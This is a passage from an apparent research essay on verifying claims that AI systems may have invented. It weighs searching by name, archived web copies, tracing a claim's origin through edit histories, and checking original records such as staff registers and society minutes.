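**Searching by name.** A page that repeats Varnholt's invented medal will rank highly for a query that names the medal, since few other pages contain those words. In a search for "Ilse Varnholt", it competes with every other page about her. FActScore similarly starts from the subject's Wikipedia page. Searching by name doesn't help when so little exists about a person that every page reaches the top ten. It can also miss good evidence, because a botanical society's list of medal winners may mention her only once and rank poorly for her name. A checker could run both searches and give less weight to a claim that appears only when the query contains it. For someone like Bill Adair, a search by name can still return the article in which he is confused with a baseball player.

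A web page saved in 2021 can't repeat something a chatbot first made up in 2025. Researchers need real saved copies, such as Common Crawl's, not just a date filter on a live search. A checker loses little by using old copies for claims about a botanist who worked in the 1930s, but they are useless for claims about SpaceX's listing. They also keep older human mistakes, including the coati's nickname and the wrong year in Varnholt's article. A checker could search the old copy for events before 2022 and the live web for everything later. A medal from 1950 that appears only on pages written since 2023 is suspicious, although a newly digitised archive would produce the same pattern.

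**Tracing the source.** Yu and colleagues propose recording where the information on each page came from, and flagging fluent pages with few citations before they enter a search index. A checker could then count independent origins instead of pages. Checkers could also compare dates, since Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit. The newspaper article that Wikipedia cited for the coati's nickname was newer than the edit that added the nickname. However, claims often can't be traced to a source, as Walden and colleagues found for most of those in the opening sections of Wikipedia biographies. Grokipedia's records are worse because, after a mass rewrite in March 2026, its log began to show some accepted edits as rejected. In an example from DiResta and Robertson, the article on the actress Prunella Scales seems to contain the changes from nine edits that the log now lists as rejected.

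**Going to original records.** The university's staff register would settle the year Varnholt arrived, and the society's minutes might settle the medal. Neither depends on what a chatbot or an encyclopedia has written since. A clerk may have entered the wrong year, but that mistake would have a different cause from the model's unless the model had learned from the same register. The main obstacles are practical. Many registers aren't online, and someone has to find the right one, read it and check that it refers to the right person. That is too slow for every claim, though it may be feasible for a few hundred. The program must also use the record it receives. Researchers can test this by changing the year in a copy of the register and seeing whether the verdict changes.
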